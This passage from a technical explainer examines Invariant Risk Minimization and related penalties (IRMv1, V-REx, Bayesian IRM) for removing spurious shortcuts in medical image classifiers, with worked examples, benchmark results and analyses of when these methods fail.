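Example 1 shows why the squared distance between $w$ and the classifier that is optimal in that environment, an obvious choice for $D$, fails. Suppose the representation is $(X_1,\,cX_2)$, so $c$ scales $X_2$, and let $w=(1,0)$, which uses only $X_1$. At $c=0$ the distance is zero, as it should be. At any other value of $c$, the optimal classifier's weight on $cX_2$ is $0.909/c$ when $\sigma^2=10$, which grows as $c$ shrinks. The squared distance is 1.65 at $c=1$, 83 at $c=0.1$ and more than 8,000 at $c=0.01$. Training changes $c$ in small steps, so the penalty would keep rising as $c$ approached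 the correct value of 0. Training could lower the penalty by increasing $c$, which would keep more of $X_2$ in the representation.

The problem comes from a matrix inversion. For a linear classifier with squared error, the optimal $w$ solves $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, where $\Phi$ is short for $\Phi(X^e)$, and solving for $w$ means inverting the matrix on the left. Arjovsky and colleagues leave the equation unsolved and measure how badly the current $w$ violates it:

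$$D_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\big\|^2.$$

In the example with $\sigma^2=10$, this equals $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does.

Training can still shrink the penalty without making the model more invariant. If it divides the representation by ten and multiplies $w$ by ten, every prediction stays the same but the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. Repeating this would make the penalty approach zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance, since the representation can absorb any rescaling or other reversible change that $w$ would have made. For linear predictors, they prove that a single fixed number, $w=1$, is enough. $\Phi$ then outputs the final score, so it now stands for the encoder and the head together.

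The last step extends the penalty beyond squared error. $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is, up to a constant factor, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to $w$, and cross-entropy has such a gradient too. This gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

For a classifier, the gradient measures how the loss at each hospital changes when all the scores are multiplied by a number close to 1. A number slightly above 1 makes the model more confident, and a number slightly below 1 makes it less confident. If either change would lower the loss at a hospital, the model is underconfident or overconfident there, and the training objective adds a penalty.

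IRMv1 imposes a weaker requirement than IRM. IRM compares the share of patients with the disease at every value of the representation, whereas IRMv1 checks only whether the scores as a whole need rescaling. A model that gives every patient a score of zero incurs no penalty, so only the ordinary loss discourages it. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

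### Computing the penalty

At each training step, the program takes two random batches of images from every environment. It computes the images' scores, multiplies them by $w=1$ and works out the average loss in each batch. It then differentiates each average with respect to $w$ and multiplies each environment's two derivatives together to get that environment's penalty. Finally, it adds up the losses and $\lambda$ times the penalties across all environments and adjusts the weights inside $\Phi$ to reduce the total, keeping $w$ at 1. If the encoder is frozen, it adjusts only the head's weights.

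The penalty uses two batches because squaring a noisy gradient estimate gives too large a value on average. If one batch gives an estimate $\hat g$ of the true gradient $g$, the average of $\hat g^2$ is $g^2$ plus the variance of $\hat g$. The product of two independent estimates averages exactly $g^2$, although it can be negative in any one step. In the invented hospitals, the sign-only predictor has a true gradient of zero, but with single batches of 100 images its squared gradients at A and B would sum to 0.0045 on average. That is almost a third of the true penalty for relying on the drain, which is 0.015, as calculated next.

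The penalty weight can be very large. The sample code from Arjovsky and colleagues multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to $\lambda=100{,}000$.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports that the timing of the penalty also matters. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned any useful features, it pushes the network towards giving every image the same score. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images, and both the losses and their gradients are close to zero even when the network relies on a shortcut. On a single artificial task, the best results came from raising the penalty after about 100 passes through the data, when the network was beginning to overfit.

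### IRMv1 at hospitals A and B

Take a predictor that uses only the drain, with a score (log-odds of pneumothorax) of $+a$ when a drain is visible and $-a$ when it is not. Let $q$ be the share of patients in whom the drain points to the right diagnosis, which is 0.9 at A and 0.8 at B. If $w$ multiplies the scores, the loss at a hospital is

$$R(w)=q\ln(1+e^{-wa})+(1-q)\ln(1+e^{wa}),$$

and its derivative at $w=1$ is $a\,(\sigma(a)-q)$.

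ERM would give $a=1.73$, which corresponds to a probability $\sigma(a)$ of 0.85. The derivative is then $1.73\times(0.85-0.90)=-0.087$ at A and $1.73\times(0.85-0.80)=0.087$ at B. The predictor is underconfident at A and overconfident at B, and no single value of $a$ is right for both. The squared derivatives add up to 0.015.

A predictor that uses only the lung sign gives scores of $\pm1.10$, which correspond to 75% confidence. That confidence is correct at both hospitals, so the predictor's penalty is zero.

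| Predictor | Loss, A and B added | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Drain only | 0.85 | 0.015 |
| Sign only | 1.12 | 0 |
| Sign and drain (the ERM model) | 0.71 | 0.0067 |

The sign-only predictor has an ordinary loss 0.28 higher than the drain-only predictor, but its total is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.28/0.015$, or about 19. Adjusting $a$ to reduce the drain-only predictor's total raises this threshold to between 19 and 20.

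Predictors that mix both features are harder for the sign-only predictor to beat than the drain-only predictor is. The ERM model, which is one such mixture, has a lower loss and a smaller penalty than the drain-only predictor, and it stays ahead of the sign-only predictor until $\lambda$ is about 62. Other mixtures stay ahead at larger values of $\lambda$. Among predictors that use a weighted sum of the sign and the drain, only the sign-only predictor and the one that ignores both features have a penalty of exactly zero. For any finite $\lambda$, the best weighted sum still gives the drain a little weight.

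With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the best weights are about 0.16 for the drain and 1.21 for the sign, compared with 1.73 and 1.10 under ERM. At hospital C, where no drain is visible, the IRM model would give a patient with the lung sign a 74% probability of pneumothorax and a patient without it 20%. The correct figures are 75% and 25%. The IRM model would detect 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax, and the ERM model would detect none.

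### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM has the same structure as this example, with colour in place of the drain and the shape of the digit in place of the lung sign. Arjovsky and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained a small network to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped the label of a random quarter of the images, so shape gives the right answer 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, so that colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

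| Model | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

These are averages over ten runs. The ERM network relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the correlation reversed. The IRM network was less accurate than the ERM network in training but almost 50 percentage points more accurate on the test. It came within about six points of a network that received no colour information, although IRM training did not specify that colour was the problem. When Arjovsky and colleagues compared the IRM network's scores with the true labels, they found that it was only approximately invariant, with the largest discrepancies at extreme scores. They suspect that there were too few images with such scores to estimate the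 differences well.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" also reports tests of IRM on eight more complicated versions of its Example 1, some with hidden variables that influenced both the inputs and the target. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

All these tasks were built to contain one stable feature and one unstable one, so they show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. They offer less guidance on how to make it work in practice. A developer has to choose $\lambda$ and when to raise it, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that results on Colored MNIST used settings tuned on the test set. A developer with no images from the hospital where the model will be used can't do that. The usual alternative is to tune on images held out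 from the training environments, but colour still predicts the label in those images, so this favours settings that rely on colour.

DomainBed, a test suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, does not require access to the test environment. When settings were chosen on held-out training data, IRM scored 51.8% on the suite's version of Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%. The two methods were within 1.3 points of each other on three other image datasets. The 51.8% is not directly comparable with the original 66.9%, because DomainBed uses its own training and testing procedure, but IRM no longer had an advantage over ERM.

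Lopez-Paz now concedes that the evidence that IRM was better than ERM was limited. He blames the small amount of information in a single label, which leaves many explanations possible, and the difficulty of the original optimisation problem, which made approximations such as IRMv1 necessary.

### V-REx

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx, which needs no gradient with respect to a fixed classifier. It penalises the variance of the losses across the $m$ training environments:

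$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta),\dots,R^m(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a model that relies on a spurious correlation will do better where the correlation is stronger. At the invented hospitals, the drain-only predictor has a loss of 0.34 at A and 0.51 at B, a variance of 0.0075. The sign-only predictor has a loss of 0.56 at both and so pays nothing. To make the losses equal, V-REx may have to do worse in the environment where the model was doing best.

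V-REx did about as well as IRM on Colored MNIST, with a test accuracy of 68.7%, and scored 52.1% on DomainBed's version. It did better than IRM on variants of the task in which the mix of digits or colours also differed between the training environments. In the most unbalanced of these, IRM did not beat chance with any of 340 randomly chosen settings. V-REx beat chance with between 2% and 24% of them, so it also needed careful tuning.

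V-REx fails when the label is harder to predict in some environments than in others, because its penalty doesn't distinguish differences in error caused by a shortcut from those caused by noise. In Example 1, the correct predictor, $\hat Y=X_1$, has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalises it. The predictor $\hat Y=X_2$ has an error of exactly 1 in both, so its penalty is zero. With a large $\beta$, V-REx therefore selects $X_2$, the variable that IRM is meant to exclude. IRMv1 does penalise $\hat Y=X_2$, because the best coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, rather than 1.

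Hospitals can easily differ in this way. Mount Sinai had looser labels and sicker patients than the NIH, so a model that used only real signs of pneumonia could have had a higher loss there, and V-REx would have penalised it for the difference.

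## When does IRM fail to remove a spurious feature?

A model can satisfy IRM's condition at every training hospital and still rely on a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the model is linear and the training environments are numerous and varied enough. An image network trained on data from a few hospitals meets neither requirement, and later work has found several ways such a model can fail.

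### The guarantee for linear models

The theorem assumes that the label is a weighted sum of some stable features plus noise. The model's input is $d$ numbers that mix these features linearly with unstable ones. The unstable features may depend on the noise in any way, for instance because they are effects of the label. The theorem also assumes that a linear map can recover the stable features from the mixture.

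Suppose a linear representation keeps $r$ independent combinations of the $d$ numbers and elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments. The predictor is then invariant in every possible environment, provided that the number of training environments exceeds

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

and that they lie in "linear general position". Roughly, this means that each new environment rules out one more way in which a predictor could look invariant by accident.

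For a linear layer on top of BiomedCLIP's 512 numbers, the theorem requires more than 258 environments if the layer keeps 256 combinations of those numbers, and more than 1,023 if it keeps only one. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried to formulate a similar condition for non-linear models but could not.

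Even a predictor that is invariant everywhere may not have the lowest worst-case loss. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) construct an example with two features that are each invariant but cannot be combined into an invariant predictor. The first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second is sometimes neutral, and so uninformative. How often this happens varies between environments, so its loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50, the loss of predicting nothing. If the second feature is often informative in all the training environments, IRM selects it and does worse in environments where it is more often neutral. A medical equivalent would be a sign of disease that always means the same thing but is rarely visible at a new hospital.

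*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which an invariant predictor minimises the worst-case loss. The main condition is that, in some possible environment, the features the predictor does not use add no information. Hospital C in the invented example meets this condition because no image there shows a drain. The predictor based on the lung sign has a loss of 0.56 at every hospital, and no predictor can do better at C, so none can have a lower worst-case loss.

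### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study classification with stable features and $d_e$ unstable ones. All the features are normally distributed with means that depend on the label, and the means of the unstable features also depend on the environment. With a linear model and unlimited data from $E$ environments, IRM finds the right predictor, which uses only stable features, when $E>d_e$. When $E\le d_e$, the best solution to the IRM problem generally uses unstable features.

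Extending the invented example shows why. Suppose some X-rays from hospitals A and B also show a ward marker, a letter placed by the radiographer. The drain agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases at A and 80% at B, as before, while the marker agrees in 80% at A and 90% at B. The drain and the marker occur independently among patients with the same diagnosis.

| Features visible | Share with pneumothorax, A | Share with pneumothorax, B |
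|---|---|---|
| Drain and marker | 97% | 97% |
| Drain only | 69% | 31% |
| Marker only | 31% | 69% |
| Exactly one of the two | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 3% | 3% |

Neither the drain nor the marker is invariant alone, but the number of them visible in an image is. This count also predicts pneumothorax better than the lung sign does, with a loss of 0.27 at each hospital compared with 0.56. IRM would therefore choose a predictor that uses both the count and the lung sign. If no image at hospital C shows a drain or a marker, the model will give patients there an 8% probability of pneumothorax with the lung sign and 1% without it, the same probabilities ERM would give.

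A spurious feature that is simply present or absent has the same link to the diagnosis at every hospital only if the rates happen to coincide. Kamath and colleagues prove that when the inputs can take only finitely many values and their probabilities vary smoothly enough between environments, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify the right set of invariant predictors. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead analyse unstable features that are continuous measurements, which a model can combine with any weights. If there are at least as many of these features as hospitals, then for nearly any set of hospitals, some weighted sum of them has the same link to the diagnosis at every hospital. With 100 unstable features and five hospitals, 96 independent combinations can remain in the representation. An encoder also outputs continuous numbers, so the result from Rosenfeld and colleagues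 is probably the better guide to medical models.

### Non-linear models that only look invariant

A non-linear model can behave differently on different kinds of images. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to construct a predictor that relies on only the stable features for images resembling the training data and on all the features for other images. At the invented hospitals, such a model would use only the lung sign for nearly every image from A and B, but it would also use the drain for images that looked as if they came from elsewhere.

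The predictor's IRM penalty is tiny because hardly any training images fall into the second group. With 100 unstable features, one version of the predictor differs from the right one on no more than about four training images in a million. But at a new hospital where the unstable features differ enough from those seen in training, the predictor matches ERM on nearly every image. If the link between those features and the disease is also strongly reversed there, almost all its predictions can be wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ERM for non-linear models, because avoiding the problem would require training environments that cover the range of possible ones, and ERM should then do well too.

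The proof doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because it shows that a bad predictor with a very small penalty exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the constructed model switches abruptly at the edge of the training data, and that it is hard to tell whether the networks people train resemble it. The proof does rule out a general guarantee that a small penalty on the training data means invariance elsewhere.

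### Predictors that satisfy IRMv1 but not IRM

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it checks only whether all the scores in an environment need rescaling together. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this in a simplified version of Colored MNIST whose only inputs are shape and colour. Shape matches the label in 90% of cases in every environment. Colour matches it in 80% and 75% of cases in the two training environments and in 10% in the test environment. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

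| Predictor | Training loss, colour 80% | Training loss, colour 75% | Test loss, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 ends up relying on colour more than ERM does, yet its penalty is zero because two errors cancel out. When shape and colour agree, the predictor is slightly overconfident: it gives the label they indicate a probability of 97.8%, while the true figures in the two environments are 97.3% and 96.4%. When they disagree, it is underconfident, giving the label indicated by shape a probability of 64.7% when the true figures are 69.2% and 75%. Rescaling all the scores would improve the predictions for one group and worsen them for the other, and these effects balance, so the gradient is zero in both environments. Full IRM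 rules out this predictor because its condition applies to each group separately.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes the problem to restricting IRM to linear classifiers, which replaces a condition on every output value with a single average that depends on the environment.

Adding environments doesn't change the solution as long as colour matches the label in more than 72% of cases in each. Raising the penalty weight increases the reliance on colour. All the predictors except the one that always gives zero still follow shape when it conflicts with colour, so they would have the same 90% accuracy in the test environment, but relying on colour makes their probabilities worse. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with cross-entropy, but not with the rates in the original Colored MNIST, which are also the rates in the invented hospitals.

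They also trained neural networks on coloured digits with the problematic rates, using 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 lost the advantage over ERM that it had shown on the original data, and the two methods had about the same test loss. The theory predicts that a perfectly trained IRMv1 model would do worse than ERM, and this gap was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

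A very large penalty weight causes another problem when data are limited. In a version with three environments, a strict form of IRMv1 that required a penalty of zero found an invariant predictor when given the exact rates at which shape and colour match the label. When Kamath and colleagues changed those rates by half a percentage point or less, about the error one might expect with several thousand images per environment, it could only predict zero for every image. The penalty weight therefore has to suit the amount of data, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

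One type of repair returns to the original IRM problem, which chooses the representation and the best classifier at two separate levels. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) proposes such a method, BLOC-IRM, which trains one classifier by consensus across environments, whereas the earlier IRM-Game needs a separate classifier for each environment.

### Networks that recognise the environment

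IRM compares hospitals only where their images have the same representation. If a network represents every image from hospital A differently from every image from hospital B, there is nothing to compare, and IRM's invariance condition holds automatically. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether networks do this, using a harder version of Colored MNIST. The first class made up 90% of the images in one training environment and only 10% in the other. Colour helped to predict both the environment and the class.

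A model that recognised the environment perfectly and ignored everything else could predict a probability of 90% in one environment and 10% in the other. These probabilities are correct, so its IRM penalty would be zero. It would also be right in 90% of cases, compared with 75% for a model that used the shape of the digit. The original Colored MNIST doesn't expose this weakness, because its two training environments have the same share of each class and similar colours.

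The extreme case is a dataset in which each source supplies only one label, such as the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt. A network that recognises the source predicts every training label correctly, so its loss and IRM penalty are both zero. The IRM objective therefore does not favour signs of disease over signs of the source, whatever the penalty weight. Zech and colleagues found that medical-imaging networks can recognise the source.

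The proposed repair adds a second penalty, called conditional distribution matching. Among images with the same label, the representation must have the same distribution in every environment, which a representation of the environment itself violates. Guo and colleagues tried two versions and report the better one's test accuracy as follows, where a higher $\rho$ means a stronger link between colour, class and environment:

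| Method | $\rho=0.8$ | $\rho=0.85$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with distribution matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Network that sees only greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

IRM remained well ahead of ERM even where it failed to reach 60%, so the networks did not abandon shape altogether. The repair helped considerably at the first two settings and made no difference at the third. Distribution matching without IRM reached only about 30% at best, and balancing the two classes within each environment did not rescue ordinary IRM. (Differences in prevalence between real hospitals are a matter for the next section.)

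Matching distributions can also remove useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching fails if the stable features themselves are distributed differently across environments, for example if some digits are more common in one environment. If one hospital treats patients with larger pneumothoraces, its images of the disease look different because the disease itself is different, and the extra penalty would push the encoder to remove that difference.

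### Networks that memorise the training images

A network that perfectly fits every training image satisfies IRM whatever features it uses. Its loss is zero at every hospital, and since a loss can't be negative, no other classifier could do better at any of them. Lin and colleagues prove that any such network therefore solves both IRM and IRMv1. The argument also applies to V-REx, because the loss doesn't vary between hospitals.

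The penalty nearly disappears before the fit is perfect. If a network assigns a probability of 99.99% to the correct label of every training image, its IRMv1 penalty at two hospitals adds up to about 0.0000017. That is almost 9,000 times smaller than the drain-only predictor's penalty of 0.015 in the previous section, although the memorising network may rely on the drain just as much for new patients.

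Lin and colleagues trained ordinary networks on Colored MNIST and measured the IRM penalty without using it in training. They also measured the share of test images whose predictions could change if the colour changed. Both figures rose early in training as the networks learned to use colour. The penalty later fell to zero as the networks memorised the training images, but 60–70% of the predictions still depended on colour. The penalty reached zero sooner in larger networks and with less training data.

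Medical datasets are often small and encoders large, so fine-tuning a whole encoder with IRM seems particularly risky. Training only a linear head on a frozen encoder is less risky, because a few hundred weights usually can't memorise tens of thousands of images, though they can memorise a few hundred. But a model can be too simple for IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example $Y=X^2$, where the spread of $X$ varies between environments. The relationship is the same in every environment, but the only invariant linear rule is to predict zero.

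Lin and colleagues' proposed fix, Bayesian IRM, replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. At each training step, it estimates one distribution from the pooled data and another from each environment's data, keeping all of them close to the same starting assumption. It then penalises the representation if an environment's own classifiers predict that environment's labels better than the shared ones do. Because many classifiers contribute to the penalty, it depends less on any one that happens to fit the training images. Lin and colleagues report consistent and significant improvements over earlier forms of IRM on four datasets.

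A more recent method addresses the lack of variety in the training data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 tends to overfit by relying on spurious features. It extrapolates IRMv1's penalty beyond the training distributions to mimic more varied environments. The method did well in small simulations and with networks large enough to memorise their data. It presumably can't help with a shortcut that is equally reliable at every training hospital, because there is then no difference between hospitals to extrapolate.

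Better accuracy on one shifted test set doesn't prove that a modified version of IRM has learned invariant features. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) therefore compares the variants by calibration, or how closely their predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies of outcomes. This is a sensible test, since IRM requires the same probabilities to be correct in every environment.

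### When IRM should do better than ordinary training

IRM may still be worth using despite these failures. Ahuja and colleagues compare how much data IRM and ERM need under different kinds of shift, and find that the result depends on how the spurious correlation arises.

Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes between environments, but the relationship between the whole image and the label stays the same. ERM and IRM then reach the same solution with enough data, and they need similar amounts of it. With a million candidate models and a 5% allowed chance of failure, the part of the bound on the amount of data needed that depends on the number of models is only about 4% larger for IRM.

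The other case includes unstable features that are effects of the label, such as a chest drain inserted to treat a pneumothorax, and features that share a cause with the label. ERM remains biased here even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right solution if the number of images grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed penalty. Halving the allowed penalty therefore requires four times as many images. They corrected an error in an earlier version of this proof, but the main results did not change.

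The more serious obstacle is the number of environments, which has to grow in proportion to $n^p$ for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs. Doubling the number of inputs to a quadratic model therefore quadruples the environments needed. This reply to the critics confirms that IRM can succeed where ERM can't, but under conditions that few medical datasets could meet.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on four versions of Colored MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. IRM and ERM did about equally well under covariate shift, and IRM did better on the other three. But where colour and label had a common cause, IRM's error rate was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

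The source of the medical labels may therefore matter. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label images by looking at them, the relationship between image and label is often stable, and ERM has a good chance of success. They contrast this with an X-ray labelled from a biopsy result, where the label does not come from the image and IRM may have more to offer. Puli and colleagues showed that networks can learn a shortcut even when a real feature determines the label perfectly, but the analysis of covariate shift gives no reason to expect IRM to correct this.

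*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) examines when solving the IRM problem also minimises the worst-case loss, and notes that few guarantees exist. Because it concerns the full two-level problem, its results don't guarantee the same for IRMv1, which may accept predictors that the full problem excludes.

### Why IRM did not beat ERM on DomainBed

Theoretical work suggests three explanations for why IRM did no better than ERM on DomainBed's Colored MNIST and other image datasets. The first is that people label photographs by looking at them, so by the argument above neither method should have a clear advantage. Guo and colleagues suggest that the networks' large representations let images from different environments stay separate, which makes IRM's condition ineffective. Lin and colleagues attribute IRM's results to memorisation. All three explanations could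 apply, and DomainBed's scores alone can't show which do.

The first explanation does not fit Colored MNIST, where colour depends on the label and IRM should have an advantage. The choice of settings is a more likely cause there. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks with random settings on the original version, IRMv1 generally had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 network that performed best in the training environments did worse in the test environment than a model that predicts zero for every image. Guo and colleagues also selected networks without using the test environment, by their loss on held-out training images, and IRM still beat ERM by more than 20 points on their harder dataset. Selection without test data can therefore work, but a developer cannot reliably know in advance whether it will.

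## Can hospitals, scanners and patient groups serve as environments?

IRM needs environments across which real signs of disease predict the diagnosis equally well, while the predictive strength of shortcuts varies. The invented hospitals A and B meet this requirement partly because half of the patients at each have a pneumothorax. Prevalence differs between real hospitals, and that difference alone can make IRM penalise a real sign.

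### When the disease causes the image

Castro and colleagues call a prediction task *causal* if the image causes the label and *anticausal* if the label causes the image. To tell them apart, they ask whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, so predicting it from a photograph of the skin is anticausal. A dermatologist's impression of the photograph might change, so predicting that impression is causal. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

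IRM assumes, as Ahuja and colleagues put it, that some representation gives the same expected label in every environment. But when the disease causes the image, what tends to stay the same is how often patients with the disease show the sign. Suppose that the lung sign keeps the 75% rates it has at the invented hospitals. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, then

$$P(\text{pneumothorax}\mid\text{sign})=\frac{0.75\,\pi}{0.75\,\pi+0.25\,(1-\pi)}.$$

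This is 75% at a prevalence of 50% but only 25% at a prevalence of 10%.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes differences in scanners and patient populations as covariate shift, in which the probability of each label given the image stays the same. This assumption is reasonable when doctors assign labels by reading the image, but not when the disease is confirmed by other means and is five times as common in one population as in another. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) calls the naive causally invariant predictor "vacuous" in anticausal problems. If every feature of the image is an effect of the disease, a predictor that uses only causes of the disease cannot use any of them.

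Suppose a chest unit where 50% of patients have pneumothorax and a general clinic where 10% do supply equal numbers of training images. The sign-only predictor with the lowest pooled loss gives patients with the sign a 56% probability of pneumothorax, which is too low for the chest unit and too high for the clinic. Its IRMv1 penalty is 0.019, higher than the 0.015 for the drain-only predictor at hospitals A and B.

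A shortcut may satisfy the condition that the sign violates. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 patients at the chest unit have a drain, compared with 100 of every 1,000 at the clinic. At both sites, 82% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, as do 2% of those without one. The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction explained below.

| Patients | Share with pneumothorax, chest unit | Share with pneumothorax, clinic | Clinic, reweighted to 50% prevalence |
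|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Sign absent | 25% | 4% | 25% |
| Drain present | 82% | 82% | 98% |
| Drain absent | 2% | 2% | 16% |

Without the correction, the drain satisfies IRM's condition but the lung sign doesn't. The two together also satisfy it, because the sign multiplies the odds by the same amount at both sites. IRM would therefore choose the model that uses both, as ERM would. At hospital C, where no image shows a drain, that model would give patients with the lung sign a 6% probability of pneumothorax. The drain's rates match exactly only because the example was built that way, but the sign violates the condition whenever prevalence differs.

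### Equalising prevalence

The usual correction gives each training case the weight $p_{\text{target}}(y)/p_{\text{site}}(y)$, the target share of its label divided by the actual share at its site. To bring the share of pneumothorax cases at the clinic to 50%, each patient with a pneumothorax gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and each patient without one gets $0.5/0.9=0.56$. After weighting, the probability of pneumothorax given the sign is the same at both sites, but the probability given the drain still differs, so IRM would now keep the sign and exclude the drain.

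This is harder with a rare disease. The pneumonia rate in the NIH images that Zech and colleagues used was 1.2%, so each image with pneumonia would have to count about 82 times as much as one without. A random batch of 100 images would contain about one case of pneumonia, so the penalty would vary greatly from batch to batch. The trained model's probabilities also correspond to a prevalence of 50%, so they need adjusting for each hospital. A later section discusses this kind of recalibration without IRM.

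Reweighting by prevalence also assumes that the disease looks the same and is labelled by the same criteria at every site. It cannot correct for a difference like Mount Sinai's looser definition of pneumonia. Castro and colleagues call such differences annotation shift and see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labels differ. Hospitals may have to relabel some of their images.

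### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

A different condition avoids the problem with prevalence. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, ask what must be true of a model whose predictions would not change if some irrelevant factor $Z$ changed. In an anticausal task, its predictions must satisfy

$$f(X)\perp Z\mid Y.$$

This condition requires the model's scores to have the same distribution among patients with the same diagnosis, whatever the value of $Z$. Prevalence doesn't affect it, because it only compares patients who share a diagnosis. IRM instead compares diagnoses among patients with the same representation. The lung sign satisfies the condition at the chest unit and the clinic, because 75% of patients with a pneumothorax have the sign at each site.

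For causal tasks in which $Z$ and the label share a cause, the condition is $f(X)\perp Z$, without conditioning on the diagnosis. Veitch and colleagues turned both conditions into training penalties and tested them on text. In one anticausal task, they altered common words such as "the" so that the alteration correlated with product review scores. Switching the alteration changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews with the matching penalty and 2.8% at best with the wrong one. On unaltered reviews from another anticausal task, the wrong penalty made models more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Developers therefore need to know how their labels arose, and medical datasets don't always make this clear.

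The condition has two limits in medicine. Veitch and colleagues' guarantee for new settings assumes that prevalence stays the same, since a change in prevalence alters a model's average loss even without a shortcut. Like Zheng and Makar, they also assume that neither the label nor $Z$ causes the other, which is not true of chest drains. If patients with drains tend to have larger pneumothoraces, a good detector will give them higher scores, and the penalty will discourage this difference.

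Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combine weighting with a penalty. They label the suspected shortcut $V$ in the training data and give each case the weight

$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)},$$

which makes the diagnosis independent of the shortcut. They then penalise differences between the representations of patients with and without the shortcut.

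They tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They left out most women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Overall prevalence was 30%, so a woman without pneumonia gets a weight of 7 and a woman with pneumonia a weight of one third. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs.

| Training method | Test data with the same link between sex and pneumonia | Test data with no link |
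|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weighting and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Penalty within each diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Risk extrapolation, the approach behind V-REx | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The penalty within each diagnosis enforces the anticausal condition above, but it did worse than weighting plus a penalty. Makar and colleagues suspect that this penalty is unstable because it divides small batches by diagnosis. They say risk extrapolation did poorly because it does not correct for the biased sampling. The study did not test IRM, and its artificial correlation was stronger than most real ones, but it supports correcting the link between shortcut and label before imposing invariance.

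### When each source supplies only one label

The weights above require every combination of diagnosis and shortcut to occur in the training data. The COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt lacks some of these combinations, because each source supplied only one label. The formula would divide by zero for a negative image from the positive source.

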